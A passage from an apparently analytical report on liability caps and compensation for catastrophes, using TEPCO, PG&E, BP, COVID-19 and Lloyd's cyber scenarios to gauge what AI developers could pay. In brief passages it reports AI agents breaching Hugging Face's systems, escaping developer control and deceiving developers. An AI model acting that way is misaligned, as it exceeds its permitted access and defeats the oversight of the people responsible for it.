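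Even if the shareholders win, TEPCO will collect almost nothing, because four former executives cannot pay an average of ¥3.3 trillion each. The case matters more for its effect on managers' incentives. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to take care, but an executive who could lose a house and a pension may still be cautious. The strength of that threat depends on how likely a court is to find the danger foreseeable, and Japanese courts have disagreed about that on the same facts.

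### PG&E's bankruptcy and the trust for fire victims

PG&E's power lines and other equipment started several of California's worst wildfires, including a series north of San Francisco in October 2017 and the Camp Fire in November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California law can make a utility pay for property damage from such fires even if it was not negligent. PG&E estimated its liabilities at more than $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

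PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion to settle claims for wildfire losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Insurers that had already paid their customers' claims received $11 billion and local governments received $1 billion, all in cash. The remaining $13.5 billion went to a trust for fire victims, half in cash and half in PG&E shares.

The trust received about 478 million shares and needed about $14 for each to reach its full value. In 2021 the price was close to $10, as United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better* reported, so the trust was about $2 billion short. Its managers waited for the price to recover and sold the last shares in December 2023 for nearly $18 each. Those sales brought the total for victims to more than $14 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*.

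Paying victims in shares made them investors in the company that had harmed them. If PG&E had started another large fire in 2021, its share price would have fallen, reducing their compensation. Victims also waited more than two years after the Camp Fire for the first proportional payments, which began in March 2021 at 30% of each approved claim, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fire Victim Trust Has Received 250K Claims So Far* (2021). The percentage rose to 45% in February 2022, according to Fire Victim Trust's *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage* (2022), and reached 70% in October 2024.

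The final payment, in October 2026, brought the share of awards paid to 71.25%. In all, the Fire Victim Trust (2026) has paid $13.96 billion, or about $211,000 per claimant, on awards of $19.57 billion. This includes money it recovered from other companies, such as a tree-trimming contractor.

The shares delayed the payments, but the trust still ended up with more than the $13.5 billion it was promised. Victims received less than they were owed mainly because PG&E had settled for a fixed sum before anyone had assessed the individual claims, and the awards turned out to be about $6 billion higher. The settlement effectively capped PG&E's liability at $13.5 billion on a recoverable loss of $19.57 billion.

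Victims did not clearly do worse than insurers. The insurers received $11 billion, about 55% of the roughly $20 billion they had claimed, but they got it in cash in 2020. Some victims had expected far more than they received. Cathy Yanni, who runs the trust, said she sympathised with them but that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%."

PG&E's shareholders kept part of the company, although shareholders normally come last in a bankruptcy, partly because the parties were negotiating against a deadline. In 2019 California created a fund to help utilities pay for future wildfires, with money from the utilities' shareholders and customers. PG&E could join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020, and its plan took effect on July 1 (PG&E 2026). The fund now covers part of its costs from later fires, and PG&E has already made claims on it for payments above $1.0 billion. Like the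 American nuclear scheme, the fund spreads the cost of one company's disaster across an industry.

### Why BP survived without help and the utilities did not

BP's $65 billion bill was about eight times the cash it held at the start of 2010, but about a third of its market value before the spill. PG&E's settlements were roughly three quarters of its market value before the 2017 fires, and TEPCO's bill was more than six times its market value. A highly profitable firm can absorb a loss of a third of its market value if it has time to pay. TEPCO could not have paid on its own in any plausible amount of time. Even if it could have spared ¥300 billion a year, it would have needed more than 70 years to cover the government's 2016 estimate, without any interest.

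All three firms benefited from time, but a different group had to wait for the money in each case. Governments waited for BP's settlement payments, fire victims waited for PG&E's share price to recover, and Japan's treasury is waiting for TEPCO and the other utilities to repay it. TEPCO's victims could get compensation long before TEPCO had earned the money because the state advanced it, but no one did the same for PG&E's victims.

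Both utilities also had customers who could not easily leave. Households in northern California still needed electricity after the Camp Fire, and most had no other company to deliver it. PG&E's income therefore continued through the bankruptcy, which made lenders and investors willing to finance its exit. Governments also had reason to keep the utilities running, because a failure could leave millions of people without power. A government might treat an AI developer the same way if hospitals or the armed forces relied on its models. But it could also order the developer to shut down the model that caused the disaster, which would cut off the income needed to pay any instalments. Most of the developer's customers could also switch to a rival within weeks.

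Three cases cannot show how large a bill a typical firm can survive. All three companies were big, owned valuable physical assets and sold energy, and all three are well known partly because they lasted long enough to pay large sums. Smaller firms often fail quickly. In July 2013 an unattended oil train ran into the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The small railway that operated it filed for bankruptcy a month later. An accident could also end a frontier AI developer's business, even if the developer had more money than BP had in 2010.

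## The cost of COVID-19 and of deaths on a large scale

All figures for the cost of COVID-19 are estimates of economic loss, because no company was billed for it. The best-known estimate is $16 trillion for the United States alone, more than 80 times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Almost half of the $16 trillion is lost output, and most of the rest depends on the dollar value economists assign to a death.

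### The four parts of the $16 trillion estimate

The $16 trillion estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States comes from *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020), which optimistically assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021.

| Part | Estimate | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | Gap between two official forecasts for 2020 to 2030 |
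| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | About 1.1 million survivors, each losing 35% of $7 million |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | 79 million adults at $20,000 each |
| Total (before rounding) | $16.1 trillion | |

Cutler and Summers estimated lost output by comparing the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts from January and July 2020. The gaps for 2020 through 2022 add up to $3.7 trillion. The other $3.9 trillion was a forecast of losses from 2023 to 2030, and much of it probably never happened. The IMF's *Growing Global Divergences* (2023) estimates that American output in 2023 was already above the path expected before the pandemic. A smaller error makes the estimate too low, because the output figures are in 2012 dollars and so are about 12% too small compared with the other parts.

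Cutler and Summers forecast too few deaths. They expected about 450,000 from COVID-19 and added 40% for extra deaths from other causes, but by May 2022 one million Americans had died of COVID-19, according to *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023). At $7 million each, those deaths would come to $7 trillion. The paper's estimate of the loss is lower, at $3.57 trillion, because it uses a different method that combines the effect on national income with a value for the lives lost.

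The data for the two remaining parts are weaker. Cutler and Summers had no long-term records of COVID-19 patients, so they used a finding from the SARS outbreak that a third of severe cases leave lasting damage. They assumed that people who were not hospitalized would recover completely. Doctors still disagree widely about how common long COVID is. *Economic burden of long COVID* cites expert estimates of 2% to 7% and an estimate of 36% from a review of 144 studies.

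The share of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11% in early 2019 to 41% in July 2020. But the two numbers come from different surveys, so some of the rise may reflect differences in who answered and how.

### How economists measure lost output

Lost output is the sum of yearly gaps between what economists expected an economy to produce without the pandemic and what it did produce:

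lost output = Σ (output forecast before the pandemic − actual output)

Estimates of the output lost to COVID-19 use a new forecast in place of actual output for future years. An estimate made early in a crisis is therefore mostly a prediction about the recovery, and it can change by trillions of dollars within months.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and forecasts the world economy, revised its estimate of losses from COVID-19 several times. In October 2020 it expected losses of $28 trillion by the end of 2025, according to Baltic Exchange's *‘Long ascent’ to recovery of global growth*. Three months later it expected $22 trillion for 2020 to 2025 (Malay Mail, 2021). By July 2021 the estimate was $15 trillion, but only through 2024, according to Derhally's *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says* (2021). The IMF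 then lowered its estimate to $12.5 trillion through 2024, according to Public Finance Focus' *Global recovery ‘losing momentum’ in 2022* (2022). Within days of that report, Gopinath, a senior IMF official, gave a higher figure of $13.8 trillion in the post *A Disrupted Global Recovery* (2022).

Later IMF figures look much smaller. In April 2024 the head of the IMF said the world had lost around $3.3 trillion of output since 2020 (Fortune, 2024). She probably meant the shortfall in a single year, because the IMF had estimated that output in 2023 alone was $3.6 trillion, or 3.4%, below what it had expected. That shortfall also includes the effects of the war in Ukraine, higher interest rates and extreme weather, which a comparison of actual and expected output cannot separate from the effects of the virus.

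The result is also sensitive to the forecast made before the pandemic. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If that forecast overstated growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the error would reach 0.5% of output in the fifth year and total about $1.5 trillion over all five years.

Adding the $16 trillion to the IMF's $13.8 trillion would count some lost American output twice. The two figures also aren't comparable, because the first covers the United States until 2030 and includes a monetary value for deaths and illness, while the IMF's covers the whole world until 2024 and counts only output.

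### Public restrictions and private caution

Output fell partly because governments closed businesses and partly because people chose to stay at home. How much each contributed is still disputed. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a critique of lockdowns, assumes that lockdowns caused half of the loss.

Better evidence comes from the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who used mobile phone data from the spring of 2020 to compare visits to similar American businesses on either side of local borders where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by about 60% overall, and the orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of that fall, because most customers were staying away anyway. However, visits to shops are only part of an economy, and the comparison offers little evidence about the effects of closed schools or factories abroad.

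Removing the restrictions would not have avoided their whole cost. *The optimisation of public health emergency governance* argues that a pandemic can do more economic damage without restrictions, because people still protect themselves and more of them fall ill.

In a lawsuit, a defendant would argue that a government order, or the customers' own caution, had caused the loss.

### The value of a statistical life

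Cutler and Summers' $7 million per death is a value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay, or accept, for a small change in their risk of dying. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

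Most estimates use wages. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe the extra pay for dangerous jobs as the most enduring measure of how people trade money against safety. The calculation is

value of a statistical life = extra yearly pay ÷ extra yearly risk of death

If a job has one more death per 100,000 workers each year than a similar job, and pays $140 a year more, the implied value of a statistical life is $14 million ($140 × 100,000). Dangerous jobs also differ from safer ones in skill, location and hours, so economists use statistical methods to isolate the extra pay for risk. They need data on occupation as well as industry, because an office clerk at a mining company faces far less danger than a driller. The method also assumes that workers know the risks. If they underestimate them, the extra pay will be too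 low, and so will the estimate.

US agencies set their own values for a statistical life. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department adjusts it each year for inflation and real incomes. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) uses $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on lives saved when it sets rules for two air pollutants, saying its past estimates were too uncertain (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026).

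Cutler and Summers valued a statistical life at $7 million to be cautious. At $14.1 million, their estimated costs of deaths and lasting illness would double, adding about $7 trillion to the total.

A single value per death also ignores age. In the data that Cutler and Summers used, about 79% of the dead were 65 or older. Some analysts value the years of life lost instead. Kearsley gives $611,000 per year, with future years discounted at 3% annually, so a death that shortens a life by ten years comes to about $5.2 million. By this measure, a virus that killed as many people as COVID-19, but mainly young adults, would do far more harm.

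### A scale from 100 to 1 million deaths

The middle column below uses $13 million per death, a round figure close to the transport department's value for 2023. The outer columns use the health department's low and high values.

| Deaths | At $6.6 million | At $13 million | At $21.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $660 million | $1.3 billion | $2.15 billion |
| 1,000 | $6.6 billion | $13 billion | $21.5 billion |
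| 10,000 | $66 billion | $130 billion | $215 billion |
| 100,000 | $660 billion | $1.3 trillion | $2.15 trillion |
| 1 million | $6.6 trillion | $13 trillion | $21.5 trillion |

The first row is close to the threshold in the Illinois bill SB 3444, which counts either 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, as critical. If each death is valued at $13 million, about 1,230 deaths equal the $16 billion Price-Anderson cap.

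The lower rows are less reliable. The value per death is based on what people say or show they would pay to avoid a tiny risk, and that amount may not grow in proportion when the risk is large. At $13 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would come to more than 100 times the country's yearly output, which nobody could pay. On the other hand, a disaster that kills a million people may also leave hospitals, police forces and power companies short of staff, and a fixed value per death doesn't include that harm.

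### What courts and settlements have paid per death

Damages for a death are usually well below these values because American wrongful death law mainly compensates survivors for the income and services the dead person would have provided and, in most states, for lost companionship. Few states allow damages for the value the victim placed on being alive.

For example, if a 40-year-old who earns $60,000 a year and spends a quarter of it on personal needs dies, the family loses $45,000 a year. Over 25 working years, that is worth about $780,000 today at a 3% discount rate. If a retired 80-year-old dies, the family may lose almost no income. Both deaths count as $13 million on the scale above.

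Large settlements show how widely the payments vary:

| Disaster | Deaths | Money | Average per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 (first federal fund) | 2,880 in paid claims | about $6 billion | about $2.1 million |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 (fund in a criminal settlement) | 346 | $500 million | about $1.4 million, besides private settlements |
| Surfside building collapse, Florida, 2021 | 98 | about $1 billion | about $10 million, before legal fees |
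| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | more than 5,000 (official count) | $470 million | less than $100,000 |

The Surfside families received large payments partly because there were few of them and several defendants had insurance. The Bhopal figure is calculated as if families of the dead got all the money, but hundreds of thousands of injured people also had claims, so the families received far less. A jury can award much more than any of these averages. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded $28 million for the death of one passenger in a 737 MAX crash.

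After September 11, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and let families claim from a public fund if they gave up the right to sue. Taxpayers, not the airlines, paid these awards, which averaged $2.1 million, or roughly $3.5 million in 2026 prices.

At $3.5 million per death, 10,000 deaths would cost a liable firm $35 billion, compared with $130 billion at the official value of $13 million per death. The firm would reach a $16 billion cap only at about 4,600 deaths. Low awards also weaken the incentive to take care, even for a firm with unlimited money and no cap. An $8 million safety measure that prevents one death on average would save such a firm money at $13 million per death, but not at $3.5 million.

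### How much of a pandemic's cost a court might award

Most of the pandemic harm that Cutler and Summers estimate would not be recoverable in court. Suppose a court found one company responsible for a pandemic like COVID-19, for instance because its AI model had helped someone make the virus. Most of the $7.6 trillion of lost output would be excluded, because it is income lost without injury or damage. Most of the $1.6 trillion for mental health would be excluded too, because courts rarely compensate people for distress over a disease they never caught.

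That leaves $6.9 trillion for deaths and lasting illness, with each life valued at $7 million. Valuing each life at $3.5 million would reduce this to about $3.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of the headline figure. Even that is probably too high, since most of the people who died were past working age.

Claimants would also have to prove where the virus came from. More than six years after the first cases of COVID-19, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it spread from animals or from a laboratory. Each family would then have to trace its own loss to the release through a chain of infections that nobody recorded.

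In March 2025 a US federal judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding masks and other protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case and rejected the judgment. An appeals court had already dismissed Missouri's claims about the outbreak itself, because foreign states, unlike private companies, are generally immune from such suits.

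## Modelled disasters and the harms AI could cause

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of Fukushima or COVID-19, so estimates of what such a disaster might cost have to come from scenario models. Researchers assume an event, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and calculate how much output the economy would lose. Insurers use the results to check that they could pay the claims. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published many of these scenarios, several with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. An AI model could help someone cause some of these events, although the scenarios are not about AI.

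### A cyberattack on the American power grid

In *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), hackers damage 50 large generators in the north-eastern United States in July. The regional grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. About half of the supply returns within three days and 90% within two weeks. The report also models two worse versions, in which restoring 90% takes three or four weeks. In the worst one, the hackers damage 100 generators.

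The researchers measured the loss in two ways. They first estimated what the missing electricity was worth to each type of customer, much as economists did for the 2021 blackout in Texas. This direct loss ranges from $60.9 billion in the mildest version to $222.8 billion in the worst. In the worst version, customers lose about 36 million MWh, compared with about 1 million in Texas. The direct loss then averages about $6,200 per MWh, close to the $6,733 that the Dallas Fed economists used for Texan firms.

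The second measure is the output that the United States would lose over five years. The researchers assumed that exports stop while the power is off, and that people work and spend half as much as usual. The affected region has 29.5% of the country's population, and the mildest blackout is equivalent to cutting off the whole region for 3.78 days. Over a quarter of 91 days, national spending and work therefore fall by

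0.5 × 0.295 × 3.78 ÷ 91 = 0.61%

The researchers entered this decline, lower exports and a 5% drop in market confidence into a model of the economy built by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. Modelled economic output stayed below its normal path until sometime in the third year, and the five-year loss was $243 billion. The two more severe versions of the scenario produced losses of $544 billion and $1,024 billion. These figures are in 2015 dollars, and American consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since then.

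The weakest assumption is the drop in confidence. If output had fallen by 0.61% for one quarter and then recovered, the loss would have been about $27 billion. Most of the $243 billion comes from after-effects, which depend partly on how far confidence falls. The researchers set that fall at 5%, 10% and 20% in the three versions, and these figures look like round guesses. The direct losses have a firmer basis because they can be compared with real blackouts.

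### An attack on a payments system

Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyberattack on a major financial payments system that disrupts businesses around the world, and estimated that it would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions, weighted by how likely each one is. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and has a 3.32% chance of happening within five years. The most extreme costs $16 trillion and has a 0.12% chance. The middle version has a 0.50% chance, and the published totals imply that it costs about $9 trillion. The expected loss is then

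3.32% × $2.2 trillion + 0.50% × $9 trillion + 0.12% × $16 trillion ≈ $140 billion

The mildest version has 84% of the weight, so the headline figure is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top.

The probabilities are the weakest part of this estimate. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years but also labels it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance. If the label is right, the expected loss is about three times as large. Neither figure can be checked against past attacks, because none has come close to this size.

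The extreme version is also hard to believe. Its $16 trillion loss is larger than the $13.8 trillion of output that the IMF expected the world to lose to COVID-19 through 2024. A failed payments system would have to do more economic damage than a pandemic that closed workplaces and schools in most countries, even though banks and shops could start switching to other ways of paying within days.

### Cloud outages and pandemics

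Estimates for cloud outages are far smaller. In 2018 Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR estimated that the American economy would lose $15 billion if a top cloud provider went offline for three to six days (Lloyd's, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*). Companies that run their software on the provider's computers would be unable to take orders or operate normally. Manufacturers would lose $8.6 billion, and wholesalers and retailers would lose $3.6 billion. Insurers would pay at most $3 billion of the total.

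AIR gave a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion. That seems too narrow, since it takes the length of the outage as given and cannot account for companies' greater reliance on the cloud since 2018. The assumed length is the weakest point. Amazon's cloud outage on October 20, 2025 lasted less than a day. Even after the event, the cyber-risk modeller CyberCube put the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, a 15-fold range, according to Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025).

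More recently, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses large cyber events in the United Kingdom, warned that a cloud outage could cost the country more than £1 billion and as much as £1.7 billion, according to Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn*. CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* attributes much of the risk to a few critical points on which many companies depend.

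Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a pandemic would reduce world output by $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. The central figure is almost the same as the IMF's for COVID-19. The Lloyd's estimate covers only lost output and excludes the value of the lives lost. A virus that someone made with an AI model's help could do as much economic damage as one that came from an animal, but the model's developer could be liable only for the damage from the first.

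These models' results are not strictly comparable. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* notes that most industry analyses model each cyber scenario in isolation. The difference between $15 billion for a cloud outage and $3.5 trillion for a payments attack is therefore partly due to different methods. The cloud estimate covers days of lost business in one country, while the payments estimate covers five years of lost output worldwide.

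### How California and New York define a catastrophe

Two American states have written a definition of catastrophic AI harm into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property. According to the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the model must also have done at least one of three things:

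- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

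Under both laws, the thresholds determine what developers must plan for and report, but neither law makes developers pay victims. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* specifies that it gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

Only property damage counts towards the $1 billion threshold, and most of the modelled losses are lost income or output. The mildest version of the grid attack costs the economy $243 billion. In that version, insurers pay $633 million for damaged generators, $595 million for spoiled commercial stock and $465 million for the contents of people's homes. These claims total about $1.7 billion, so the attack passes the threshold by about $700 million.

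| Scenario | Modelled loss | Would it pass a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the US grid | $243 billion to $1.02 trillion | Yes, probably by deaths and injuries as well as property damage |
| Attack on a payments system | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | Unclear, unless attackers steal money or destroy records |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion | Yes, by deaths |
| US cloud outage | $11 billion to $19 billion | Probably not, if companies lose only income |

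For the third column, we assume that a frontier model materially contributed in one of the three ways. The grid attack would probably meet the injury criterion because the researchers expect deaths in nursing homes and expect 10,000 people to fall ill after a chemical plant contaminates the water supply.

Lawyers could argue about what counts as lost property. Both laws include intangible property, so data permanently erased in an attack might qualify. A fall in share prices does not count. If it did, a minor AI incident could legally qualify as a catastrophe because the stock market fell afterwards.

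### What the AI incidents of 2026 cost

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The cost of the breach is unclear. A full estimate would include the investigation and repairs at Hugging Face, the time its customers spent checking their own systems, and any business Hugging Face lost. When hackers break into a single company, these costs usually come to millions of dollars, but they can be much higher if the intrusion spreads to customers.

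California's reporting system may not make such costs clearer. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the official form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include a loss figure. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. New York's summaries will start in 2028.

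Many incidents are not reportable. An AI agent's escape from its developer's control is reportable only if someone is hurt, the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold, or the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. A breach that cost $50 million but injured nobody might therefore leave no official record.

Even a complete record showing only cheap incidents would be weak evidence that an expensive one is unlikely. In 2015 Lloyd's observed that no widespread cyberattack had yet caused catastrophic losses at many companies at once, but NotPetya did so in 2017.

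### Whether AI made the disaster possible or worse

A developer would owe money for one of these disasters only if a court linked the harm to its model. Victims would normally have to show that the disaster would probably not have happened without it. Suppose a group of attackers has a chance p₀ of succeeding without AI and a higher chance p₁ with it. If they succeed, and if AI never hindered them, the chance that AI made the difference is

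(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If the model raised the attackers' chance of success from 10% to 30%, the probability that it caused the disaster is 67%. That meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case, which is "more likely than not". If it raised the chance from 10% to 15%, the probability is 33%, and the victims would lose. Over many attacks of this second kind, developers would pay nothing even though AI had caused a third of the disasters. In a real case, nobody would know either of the attackers' chances, so lawyers would argue over what the attackers could have done without the model.

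The state laws reflect the same idea by excluding risks from information easily available elsewhere in a similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Lloyd's stresses that a successful cyberattack takes expertise and resources, which limits how many people can attempt one. A model that gave attackers expertise they lacked would therefore have a much stronger causal link to the damage than one that saved experts a few hours.

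AI could also worsen a disaster that would have happened anyway. If attackers could have damaged 50 generators alone but damaged 100 with a model's help, the loss in the Lloyd's scenario would rise from $243 billion to $1,024 billion. The developer could argue that it was responsible for at most the additional $781 billion.

### Who misused the model

Investigators in the grid scenario never identify the attackers, so the victims turn to the companies that supplied the equipment and software for compensation. An AI developer in the same position would be an obvious target, especially if it had more money than the other companies.

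The developer's main defence would be that a criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept that a deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the damage, but generally not when the defendant should have foreseen the crime. California's law may weaken this defence because it makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A company that has published a plan for preventing cyberattacks would struggle to claim it could not have expected one.

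The defence fails completely if an AI agent caused the damage without anyone asking it to. The developer could still blame the customer for giving the agent access to a control system, or the power company for protecting its network badly. New York's law expressly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible.

### What share of the loss a court would assign

Suppose a disaster causes an economic loss of $500 billion, all of it recoverable in court, and the court finds the developer 20% responsible. The developer owes

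$500 billion × 20% = $100 billion

This assumes that each defendant pays only its own share, which is the rule in many American states. Under joint and several liability, the developer could owe the full $500 billion if the attackers disappeared and the others could not pay.

Courts would not award the whole economic loss, so a more realistic formula has another factor. If E is the economic loss, r the fraction of it that courts would award and s the developer's share, the recoverable loss against the developer is

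L = E · r · s

For a $500 billion disaster, this gives:

| Fraction that courts would award (r) | 5% share | 20% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| 30% | $7.5 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| 5% | $1.25 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |

There is little evidence on what r and s would be, but Lloyd's did model the lawsuits that follow the grid attack in its scenario. Power companies sue the makers of the generators, control systems and security software and recover about 90% of what they claim. The software companies' contracts limit their liability, but the courts refuse to apply those limits. In the middle version of the scenario, which costs the economy $544 billion, the defendants' insurers pay $2.4 billion, or 0.4% of the loss.

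This is probably too low for an AI developer. The power companies claim only what their own insurers did not pay, and the $2.4 billion leaves out anything the defendants owe beyond their insurance. If the power companies' insurers also sued and recovered everything they had paid for generators and lost sales, the total would rise to about $8.7 billion, or 1.6% of the loss. The remaining gap exists mainly because most of the $544 billion is output lost by people and businesses who, in the scenario, have no claim against the suppliers.

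Deaths and injuries would change the result, because courts award compensation for them. If $3.5 trillion of the American cost of a pandemic like COVID-19 were recoverable, a developer liable for 20% of that would owe $700 billion.

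## Which losses a developer could pay

Whether a $16 billion liability cap reduces what victims receive depends on both the disaster and the developer. The table below covers twelve losses and four developers, and uses liquid funds as the first measure of what each developer could pay.

### Twelve losses under a $16 billion cap

Each entry shows which of three bands a loss falls into. "Full" means the loss is below the cap and the developer can pay it. "Middle" means the loss exceeds the cap, but the developer could pay it in full if there were no cap. "Beyond" means the loss is more than the developer could pay.

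Anthropic has $237 billion in liquid funds, and only Berkshire Hathaway and Alphabet have more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. If that ranking is right, Alphabet has more than $237 billion, far above the $96 billion in its 2024 accounts. The small developer in the table is Mistral, whose funds are taken to be the roughly $2 billion it raised in September 2025. The table also includes Hurricane Katrina, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses as a yardstick for AI disasters.

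| Disaster or scenario | Loss | Anthropic ($237 billion) | OpenAI ($73 billion, unconfirmed) | Alphabet (over $237 billion) | Mistral ($2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
| US cloud outage (modelled) | $15 billion | Full | Full | Full | Beyond |
| PG&E wildfires (settlements) | $25 billion | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
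| Deepwater Horizon (BP's bill) | $65 billion | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
| Texas storm | $80 billion to $130 billion | Middle | Beyond | Middle | Beyond |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | Middle | Beyond | Middle | Beyond |
| Fukushima (2016 official estimate) | $187 billion | Middle | Beyond | Middle | Beyond |
| US grid attack, mildest version (modelled) | $243 billion | Beyond | Beyond | Unclear | Beyond |
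| US grid attack, worst version (modelled) | $1.02 trillion | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond |
| Payments attack (modelled) | $3.5 trillion | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond |

Anthropic and Alphabet could pay for any disaster up to the size of Fukushima, and OpenAI for any up to the size of Deepwater Horizon. Mistral could not pay for any of the twelve disasters. Under the cap, victims of a Fukushima-sized loss would receive $16 billion from Anthropic, even though it could pay the full $187 billion.

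The table gives losses in the prices of their time, and adjusting for inflation would change a few entries. In 2026 prices, the cloud outage would cost nearly $20 billion, above the cap, and BP's bill would be around $90 billion, more than OpenAI has. The mildest grid attack exceeds Anthropic's liquid funds by only $6 billion in the table, but would exceed them by about $100 billion in 2026 prices.

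A cap of $1 billion would change nine entries. The CrowdStrike outage, NotPetya and the cloud outage would move from Full to Middle for Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet. Mistral's entries would all stay at Beyond, although its payment would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion.

A cap of $200 billion would change twelve entries from Middle to Full. Anthropic and Alphabet would pay in full for every loss from the PG&E wildfires to Fukushima, and OpenAI would do so for the wildfires and Deepwater Horizon. Anthropic's middle band would run only from $200 billion to $237 billion, and none of the twelve losses is in that range. The cap would cost victims of a disaster Anthropic caused at most $37 billion.

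### Net assets and market value

Using net assets instead of liquid funds changes only one entry. Alphabet's net assets were $325 billion at the end of 2024, so its entry for the mildest grid attack moves from Unclear to Middle. Anthropic's net assets are roughly $225 billion, still more than the Fukushima loss and less than the mildest grid attack. OpenAI and Mistral have not published accounts. Mistral's net assets are probably a few billion dollars at most, since a young company's net assets are roughly the money it has raised minus its losses.

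Market value makes a bigger difference. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on November 25, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, so the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Only these rows change:

| Disaster or scenario | Anthropic ($1.1 trillion) | OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) | Alphabet (over $2 trillion) | Mistral ($14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, NotPetya | Full | Full | Full | Full |
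| Texas storm, Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
| US grid attack, mildest version | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
| US grid attack, worst version | Middle | Middle | Middle | Beyond |
| Payments attack | Beyond | Beyond | Unclear | Beyond |

Measured by market value, OpenAI could pay for a disaster more than ten times as large as it could from its liquid funds. Market value is the most generous measure, because it assumes that a developer could convert its whole value into cash at the pre-accident price. The worst grid attack would cost about $1.4 trillion in 2026 prices, which is also more than either Anthropic or OpenAI could pay.

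### Counting only what a court might award

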